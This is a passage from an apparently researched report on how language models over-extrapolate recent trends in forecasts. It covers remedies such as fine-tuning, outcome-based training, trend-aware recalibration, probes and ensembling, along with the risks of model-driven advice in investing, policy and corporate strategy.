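Higher forecasts from the retrained model did at least go with higher returns, by 0.14 percentage points for each extra point forecast, but the forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the average squared error was about 102 squared percentage points for the original model and 86 for the retrained one. Ignoring past returns and forecasting 1.1% for every stock every month would have given an error of about 79, so retraining removed most of the avoidable error but not all of it.

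The artificial examples covered six levels of persistence, so the model could do well only by telling them apart. The stock examples all came from a market in which returns tended to reverse slightly, so the model needed only to expect a small reversal. That rule would fail where trends persist. If inflation has a persistence of 0.6 and is 10 points above its average, the best forecast is 6 points above average. The original model's weight of 0.394 would give a forecast 3.9 points above average, which is closer than the 1.2 points below average that the stock-trained model's weight of −0.120 would give.

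Gao and colleagues did not test the stock-trained model on other kinds of data, so nobody knows whether it would apply the same rule to them. It might, because GPT-4o gave almost the same forecasts when Chen and colleagues relabelled stock returns as cash flows. Once developers merge the added matrices into the model, they affect its answers to every prompt. Training on a mixture of persistent and reversing series would be safer, since no single weight would suit both.

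Fine-tuning also requires access to the parameters. Users of a closed model can do it only if the company offers it as a service.

### Training on resolved questions

Most world events have no known rational forecast, but they do have outcomes, so several research groups have trained models on questions that have already resolved, with a reward based on a scoring rule. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward for a model with 14 billion parameters. The trainers also had to choose a reward for responses with no usable number. They could give −1, the same as for the worst possible forecast, or −0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. With −0.25, the model would gain by not answering whenever the expected reward for its forecast was lower than that.

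*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Qwen3-32B, the model that Gao and colleagues retrained. For each of 5,120 questions, the model received only news published before a cutoff date and made four separate forecasts. Another model with access to later news determined the outcome. The reward for each forecast was the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. Training then made the model more likely to produce the reasoning behind the better-than-average forecasts and less likely to produce the reasoning behind the others.

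Suppose the four forecasts are 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.92, −0.51, −0.36 and −0.11, with an average of −0.47, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to 70% and 90%. Confident mistakes get very low rewards, so this doesn't push every forecast towards certainty. If similar events happen 70% of the time, always saying 90% gets an average reward of −0.76, while saying 70% gets −0.61.

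In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) later trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with five scoring rules. The table shows results from both studies. Its last row comes from *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026), which tested the retrained Qwen3-32B on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

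| Model and reward | Test questions | Brier score before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, log score | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Brier score | 965 from news events | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, log score | 965 from news events | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B, log score | 3,208 from Kalshi | 0.238 → 0.258 | 0.097 → 0.159 |

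Training clearly helped on questions like those in the training data. It also improved Qwen3-32B's forecasts much more than asking the original model seven times and taking the median, which lowered the Brier score on the Metaculus questions only to 0.239. On Kalshi, however, the trained model did worse than the original, and worse than always answering 50%.

One possible reason is that the models partly learned how often such questions resolve Yes. Only 27% of the questions in GPT-OSS-120B's training data resolved Yes, and training led the model to give low probabilities much more often. This helps on similar questions but hurts where Yes is more common. Many questions ask whether something will change, so a model could score better by learning to expect continuity, even without getting better at recognising a break.

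*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* also estimates how much of each improvement came from less bias, more information and less noise. The log score reduced noise the most, while the Brier score added the most information. But "bias" in this analysis means probabilities that are too high or too low on average. A model that is 10 points too high after rises and 10 points too low after falls has no bias in this sense, so the analysis can't show whether training reduced extrapolation.

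Newer work trains models to search for evidence as well as to forecast. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open Qwen model on about 2,100 questions. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its forecasts scored about the same as those of Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256, where lower is better) at roughly 5% of the cost. Training also almost eliminated the model's failures to submit a forecast, which had occurred in about a fifth of cases, and reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

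None of these studies sorted its questions by the preceding trend. In principle, outcome training should discourage extrapolation, because the reward falls whenever a forecast follows a trend too far. But the training questions for Qwen3-32B covered only seven months. If a trend lasted that whole time, training would have rewarded the model for following it.

### Recalibration after the fact

Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its stated probabilities using its past record. If events that the model rated at 90% happened 75% of the time, the user replaces each future 90% with 75%. Two common methods extend this to all probabilities. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve,

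corrected probability = σ(Ap + B)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the user estimates A and B from past forecasts. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. With either method, forecasts with the same stated probability always get the same correction.

Ordinary recalibration can't remove a bias that depends on the recent trend. Suppose that in 100 cases a model gives a 90% chance that a price will be above some level next month, and that half of these cases follow a rise and half follow a fall. Recalibration would replace all 100 forecasts with the same new probability, so it couldn't correct the forecasts made after a rise differently from those made after a fall.

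| | After a rise | After a fall | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Times the event happened | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Model's forecast | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| After ordinary recalibration | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| After recalibration that includes the trend | 60% | 90% | 75% |

Ordinary recalibration lowers the overall Brier score from 0.210 to 0.188 and makes the forecasts look perfectly calibrated when rises and falls are pooled. Separately, the forecasts are still 15 points too high after rises and are now 15 points too low after falls, where the original forecasts were exactly right. Including the trend in the recalibration corrects the forecasts in both groups and lowers the Brier score to 0.165.

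Ordinary recalibration applies the same correction every time a model states a given probability. This would work if the model always said 70% after a rise and 30% after a fall, when the right answer was 50% each time. But real forecasts mix the trend with other evidence, so the same probability can follow either a rise or a fall and need a different correction in each case.

Adding the trend to Platt scaling requires one more term:

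corrected probability = σ(Ap + B + C × trend)

If the trend is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall, C is about −0.9 in this example. The correction has the same weakness as the stock-trained version of Qwen, because a C estimated while prices tended to reverse would make forecasts worse once trends began to persist. The user would need to re-estimate C regularly or let it vary with how persistent the series is.

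Dai and colleagues tested recalibration on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Platt scaling reduced Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. It didn't improve how well the model ranked likely events above unlikely ones, because it applies an increasing function, which preserves the order of the forecasts. Corrections fitted to those questions failed on Kalshi questions, where Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148.

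Dai and colleagues' alternative is a small language model that reads the question along with the original forecast, so it can correct two forecasts of 90% differently. It reduced Qwen3-32B's calibration error on Kalshi to 0.059 and slightly improved the ranking of events. Its input includes neither news nor past prices, so it could correct for a trend only if the question's wording revealed one. The researchers also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts, which improved accuracy a little further. Where human forecasters extrapolate too far, this training could teach the model to do the same.

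### Statistical forecasts and code

Another remedy is to have a statistical program make the numerical forecast. For a series like those in the experiments, the program estimates the average and ρ from past values and uses them to calculate the forecast. The language model can then adjust the forecast for information the series doesn't contain, such as news of a strike.

This division of labour suits the strengths of each method. In their survey of forecasting agents, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe traditional statistical methods as strong and efficient for numerical series, but unable to use news or policy announcements unless someone first turns them into numbers. They cite a study that removed the language model from several numerical forecasting systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved.

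When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider a suitable statistical model, the weight it put on the latest month fell by only 17%. But GPT-4o had no program to estimate that model. An agent that can write and run code could estimate the model itself.

A statistical program can also extrapolate too much if its method or data are poor, as when it fits a straight line to six months of rising prices. With only 12 monthly returns, an estimate of ρ is typically off by almost 0.3 when the true value is 0, so the program needs a longer history or data from many similar series. The language model might also bring the bias back by raising the statistical forecast whenever the series has just risen. Users can check for this by recording the forecast before and after the model adjusts it, then testing whether the adjustments improve accuracy after rises and after falls.

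### Reading the model's internal state

A model's stated probability may be less reliable than the information inside its network. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reads that information with a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the network computes while processing a question to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right. The researchers trained the probe on past answers without changing the model.

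The probe's calibration error was 0.044 for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When that stated confidence was about 93%, the model was right only 70% of the time. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a general-purpose Chinese model, the probe reduced the error from 0.287 to 0.054.

These comparisons give the probe an advantage, because it was trained on past outcomes and the stated confidence was not corrected against them. On Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so ordinary recalibration might have achieved much of the same gain. In a separate mathematics test, a model trained to state its confidence accurately had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe after its confidence was recalibrated (0.125 against 0.143). A probe that is well calibrated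 on average can still be wrong after rises and falls, unless its training addresses the trend.

Probes may be more useful for finding out what drives a forecast. The researchers removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 23% of cases where this moved the forecast by more than 5 points, the model's written reasoning did not change. Across these tests and others in which they inserted a misleading article, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 84% of the time. A similar test could remove the latest price movement from a prompt. If the forecast changed a lot but the explanation did not, a user would know not to rely on the explanation to judge the trend's influence.

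### Comparing the remedies

Several of these remedies can be combined. A user could start from a statistical forecast, average several of the model's answers to reduce noise, and then recalibrate the result with the recent trend as an input.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Some of the excess weight on recent data | Only access to the model | Forecasts may just move towards the latest value |
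| Fine-tuning on example forecasts | Extrapolation in series like the examples | Access to the parameters, and rational forecasts or many outcomes | A rule that fails on other series |
| Training on resolved questions | Poor calibration and noise | Access to the parameters and thousands of dated questions | Learning the trends and Yes rate of the training period |
| Ordinary recalibration | General overconfidence or underconfidence | A record of forecasts and outcomes | Errors after rises and falls remain hidden |
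| Recalibration with the trend | Errors that depend on the recent trend | The same record, plus the trend before each forecast | The correction is wrong if persistence changes |
| Statistical forecast or code | Misjudged persistence in number series | A long history or many similar series | An unsuitable statistical method, or adjustments that restore the bias |
| Averaging several answers | Noise | Several runs or prompts | Any bias the answers share remains |
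| Reading internal states | Overstated confidence | Access to the network's internal values and thousands of past answers | Errors after rises and falls remain hidden |

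## Relying on model forecasts and strategic advice

An investor, a ministry and a company board can all consult the same model, but some would discover a bad answer sooner than others.

| User | Question that resolves soon | Question with slow or no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Will this company report higher sales next quarter? | Which shares should I hold until I retire? |
| Ministry | Will inflation exceed 3% in December? | Would a tax cut raise growth over the next decade? |
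| Company board | Will the regulator approve the merger by June? | Should we open a factory abroad? |

The evidence that forecasting agents match superforecasters comes from questions like those in the middle column, where users can check forecasts against outcomes. Suppose a model's probabilities are 10 percentage points too high whenever the recent trend is upward, and the events happen about half the time. A user would need about 200 forecasts made after rises to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. A ministry that asks ten such questions a week would reach that number in five months. A board that makes four major decisions a year would need fifty years, and it would never learn what would have happened if it had decided differently.

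For an investor, the riskiest habit is pasting in a table of past returns and asking for the next one, since models extrapolate most clearly from tables of figures. Fresh company news is a safer input. A ministry should be most careful when a boom or an epidemic may be about to turn, and when it asks about distant dates, since more capable models tended to do worse at long range in the strategy-game tests. A board's biggest questions mostly fall in the right-hand column, where there is the least evidence about any forecaster.

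### Conditional forecasts and distant dates

Most advice depends on a forecast of what will happen if the client does something. In November 2026, Alexander put such conditional forecasts first among the things AI forecasters have yet to master. The researchers he interviewed expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a new test.

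Even a perfect conditional forecast can give bad advice. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a stimulus package would prevent a recession, and the truth is as follows:

| State of the economy | How often | Ministry acts in | Recession if it acts | Recession if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 40% | 80% of cases | 40% | 60% |
| Sound | 60% | 10% of cases | 5% | 10% |

The package lowers the risk of recession in both rows. But ministries mostly act when the economy is already weakening, so a recession follows in 34% of the cases with a package and only 16% of those without one. A model that gave these two figures would answer the conditional question correctly but make the package look harmful. The ministry needs the causal answer, which is that a recession would follow in 19% of cases if it always acted and 30% if it never did.

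A forecaster can get closer to the causal answer by making separate forecasts for each state of the economy, as in the table. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team to forecast but feasible for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to find out. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real economy.

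A simpler problem with long-range forecasts is that nobody can check them in time. In a July 2026 essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two agents for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake.

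Alexander also asked the agents about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centres. They put it at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement campaigns for such a treaty, set these forecasts aside because the question was unlike those that agents have been shown to forecast well. That is a fair reason, but anyone could use it to dismiss a long-range forecast they dislike.

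### People who forecast with a model's help

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest controlled study of assisted forecasting covered here, run in 2023. The study randomly assigned 991 people to one of three chatbots and had them forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a share index, the rouble's exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on superforecasters' methods. Another used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used a weaker model instructed not to forecast.

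Average errors in the two GPT-4 Turbo groups were smaller than in the control group, by 24% with the good instructions and 28% with the bad ones. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on the result. Without it, errors were 41% smaller with the good instructions and 29% smaller with the bad ones.

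Even a biased assistant helped, and people evidently didn't just copy it. When asked directly for the number of migrants, the badly instructed model gave a figure almost six times too high, yet its users did about as well on that question as the control group. But a figure that far off looks wrong, and the experiment did not test whether people notice errors that look reasonable, such as a forecast that extends last quarter's growth.

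Some of the benefit may also have come from learning the rough size of an unfamiliar number, such as how many commercial flights operate in a day. But a ministry's economists already know the level of inflation and need help predicting how it will change.

A model's help can also make people's work worse. In a 2023 experiment by the consulting firm BCG, participants who used GPT-4 did 40% better on a creative product task but 23% worse on a business problem. McGlauflin (2023) reported in *Fortune* that ideas for the creative task were also 41% less diverse, because the model gave similar answers to different people. GPT-4 is long out of date, so we can learn little about current models from these figures, but the contrast between the tasks is still a reason to test an assistant on the work it will do.

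Supervision seems to matter when investors use language models to pick stocks. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. The models misunderstood financial concepts, carried errors from one step to the next and used outdated or invented information. With guidance and supervision, they could beat the market.

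### Models as business strategists

Models do best at strategy when the task is to choose among existing options. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested predictions about 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. About 20 models, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees compared the projects in pairs and predicted which would raise more.

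The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the money raised, compared with 0.45 for the best investor and 0.19 for the managers' combined ranking. The model's lead over the managers is statistically strong, but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Luck is also more likely to have raised the top score among twenty models than the top score among three people. In a second round with 26 other projects and no human participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest.

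The managers do better when forecasts are scored by how much money the top-ranked projects raised. Their top five raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's picks raised only 50%. This score is closer to what an investor cares about, but it depends heavily on one choice, because the largest project accounted for about two-fifths of the money raised by the five most successful.

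*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) presents a benchmark in which models and human experts manage a simulated company's money over time. The experts raised $207.1 million on average, and the models raised $92.4 million. Only 3.4% of the experts' actions were attempts to raise money, but 75% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 24% of the models' attempts. The experts seem to have waited for good conditions. A forecaster who expects today's conditions to last would have little reason to wait, but the study did not test whether extrapolation caused the models' poor timing.

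*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but were poor at adapting them, responding to competitors and finding a distinctive position. Fortune (2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in which models' workplace advice followed fashionable management ideas more closely than the facts of the case. A board could wrongly treat such advice as independent support for what its competitors are already doing.

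Good strategists often reason from past cases, so they need to choose the right ones. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) found that GPT-4 suggested many analogies, but people were better at picking those with the same underlying causes as the current situation. This finding may already be out of date, since Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models were better than people at matching cases.

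The evidence on strategy is limited. These studies cover a few tasks, mostly in simulations or with quick results, and none measures extrapolation. They also all concern companies, so they can't show how well a model would advise a ministry on a policy that takes ten years to work.

### What a second and third model add

A cautious user might ask several models and average their answers. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each of n forecasters has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error is

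s² × [1 + (n − 1)r]/n

With m independent forecasters it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

The errors of the three models in Spiro's study had a correlation (r) of 0.77, so together the models were worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Adding more models would hardly help, because this number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.3. Three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 would be worth 1.9.

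The figure of 1.2 may understate the benefit of averaging, because some of the correlation comes from chance that no forecaster could have foreseen. The table shows two situations with a correlation of 0.77. In both, a single model has an average squared error of 0.20, and averaging three models lowers it to 0.169.

| | Mostly chance | More shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error from chance | 0.154 | 0.100 |
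| Avoidable squared error, one model | 0.046 | 0.100 |
| Correlation between avoidable errors | 0 | 0.54 |
| Avoidable squared error, average of three | 0.015 | 0.069 |

Averaging removes two-thirds of the avoidable error in the first situation but less than a third in the second. A user cannot tell from the correlation of 0.77 alone which situation they are in.

If all the models share a bias, a user needs a different kind of source, such as a statistical forecast or a person with different information, which is more likely to err in a different direction. But that source has to be reasonably good. When Csaszar and colleagues gave the best investor and the best model equal weight, the correlation with the money raised was 0.67, down from 0.74 for the model alone. Combining the model with GPT-5 Mini, another strong model, raised the correlation to 0.77, but that gain could be due to chance.

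Shared errors are a bigger problem for society than for one user. Investors' mistakes partly cancel out when they differ, but investors who consult the same few models may all buy on the same day.

### How advice could feed a price trend

A Lloyds Banking Group survey cited by Saxena and colleagues found that 56% of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their finances, and that 37% of AI users used it for investment research and recommendations.

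Suppose a share rises 10% for no lasting reason. Models that see the rise raise their forecasts, their users buy, and the purchases push the price up again. The next table of returns then contains another rise. If the models put a weight of w on the latest return, and each extra point of forecast return attracts enough buying to raise the price by k points, then

next rise = k × w × latest rise

If w is 0.39, as for Qwen3-32B, and k is 1, the first rise of 10% leads to further rises of 3.9%, 1.5% and so on. The total rise is about 16%, of which the advice alone causes 6 points. If k is 0.1 because model users control little money, the advice adds only 0.4 points. If k × w reached 1, the rises would continue until something else stopped them. Nobody knows the real value of k, and investors who think the share is overpriced would lower k by selling.

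Automatic trading could increase k, because human investors often fail to act on what they expect, out of inertia or inattention. A person who reads a chatbot's advice may also fail to act on it. In the simulated markets of Ouyang and Sui, the models' trades followed their stated forecasts much more closely than earlier research had found for people. However, the models gave their forecasts and orders in the same reply, which encourages consistency.

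Saxena and colleagues tested how different models trade together by putting one copy each of six models in a market for an asset worth 60. Only two of the six had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 mixed runs, which differed only in their random settings. In 12% of the runs, the bubble formed only after a calm first half, so early prices were a poor guide to whether a market would stay stable.

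Forecasts that benefit the person using them can be worse for the market as a whole. In another test, a single advanced model joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, which tends to form bubbles. Gemini 3 Flash tried to work out what the others would predict and earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini in the same role. But bubbles peaked after only 6 periods with Gemini, compared with 9 with GPT-5 Mini.

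The experiments are sound evidence that model traders can create bubbles without outside news, but they do not show how likely this is in a real market. In Saxena and colleagues' market, six forecasts alone determine the price. Several of the advanced models also recognised the 2008 experiment, and this may have influenced their behaviour.

Replacing people with models could reduce bubbles. Human players in the original experiment produced bubbles in five of six markets, while several of the newest models produced none when they traded only with copies of themselves. The older models in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* also formed fewer bubbles than people.

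Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators require trading models to be instructed not to extrapolate. Such instructions shrank bubbles in their markets, while instructions to chase trends made them larger. But the instructions against extrapolation told the models to focus on the asset's true value, which was constant and easy to calculate in those markets but which no regulator could supply for a real share.

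### The human alternative

A biased model may still be the best adviser available, because the alternative is usually a person who is also biased. Chief financial officers were far more overconfident about the stock market than GPT-4o was about individual stocks. In the Kickstarter study, managers ranked projects barely better than chance.

But models are not always less biased than people. GPT-4o relied on the latest week's returns even more than amateur stock-pickers did, so a client needs to compare a particular model with a particular adviser on the kind of question at hand. The human evidence comes from investors, managers and finance chiefs, and a good professional adviser may do better than they did.

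It also matters which AI system the client uses. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that on ForecastBench's 100-point index, superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised agents 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61. Someone who asks a plain chatbot for a forecast is therefore using a weaker system than the agents that matched the superforecasters, although Alexander puts plain models only about six months behind.

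Price is a strong argument for models. Alexander's forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands. For most decisions nobody would hire such a team, so the alternative is a guess. Models are also easier to test than people, who remember their earlier answers. A user can ask a model the same question twenty times with one fact changed, and the answers won't influence each other as long as each conversation starts afresh.

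Harford worries mainly that people who buy a forecast miss the thinking that goes into making one. Officials who argue over scenarios learn what their plans depend on, and forecasting tournaments tend to make participants less politically polarised. De Neufville argues that a single probability is hard to act on unless the decision maker also knows the reasons for it and what would change it. A ministry can keep some of the benefit of forecasting by having its staff write down their own forecasts before they see the model's. This also stops the model's number from shifting all of theirs in the same direction.

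### Checking one piece of advice

Suppose a heat pump maker normally receives about 1,000 orders a month, but in the last four months it received 1,040, 1,100, 1,170 and 1,250. A model predicts 1,400 orders three months from now and recommends building a second factory. Before voting, the board can run four checks, repeating each prompt several times and averaging the answers to reduce noise.

Hiding the names and dates can show how much a forecast depends on what the model knows about the subject. The board's analyst gave the model the same figures as an unnamed monthly series, and it predicted 1,380, about the same as before, so its knowledge of heat pumps had contributed almost nothing to the forecast. If the prediction had fallen to 1,100, the analyst would have asked what the model knew about the company or the industry and whether it was still true.

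**Reversing the recent trend.** The analyst replaces the last four figures with 960, 900, 830 and 750, which are as far below 1,000 as the real ones are above it. The model now predicts 640. This forecast and the original 1,380 average 1,010, so the model has little overall bias toward high forecasts. But each forecast is 370 from that average, while the latest figure was only 250 from normal. The model therefore predicts that a deviation in either direction will grow by almost half in three months.

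The board can compare the forecast of 1,400 with a simple statistical one. In the company's ten years of records, about 60% of any deviation from normal remains a month later. After three months, 0.6³ × 250 = 54 would remain, which, added to the normal 1,000, gives a forecast of 1,054. This forecast could be wrong if something new, such as a better product, has permanently raised demand. The board needs evidence of such a change before it accepts 1,400.

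**The analyst asks what would break the pattern.** The model's answer is that a government grant for heat pumps is due to end in two months, so customers may be ordering early. FutureSearch's agents often found a fact like this and then gave it too little weight, so the analyst also asks for numbers. The model predicts 950 orders if the grant ends and 1,300 if the government extends it, with a 20% chance of an extension. These figures imply an expected 0.8 × 950 + 0.2 × 1,300 = 1,020 orders. The original forecast of 1,400 was higher than the model's forecast for either case.

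The board can also wait for next month's order count. The statistical forecast is 1,150 orders, but if the trend continues there will be more than 1,300. If a month's delay would do little harm, the actual count will be better evidence than another answer from the model.
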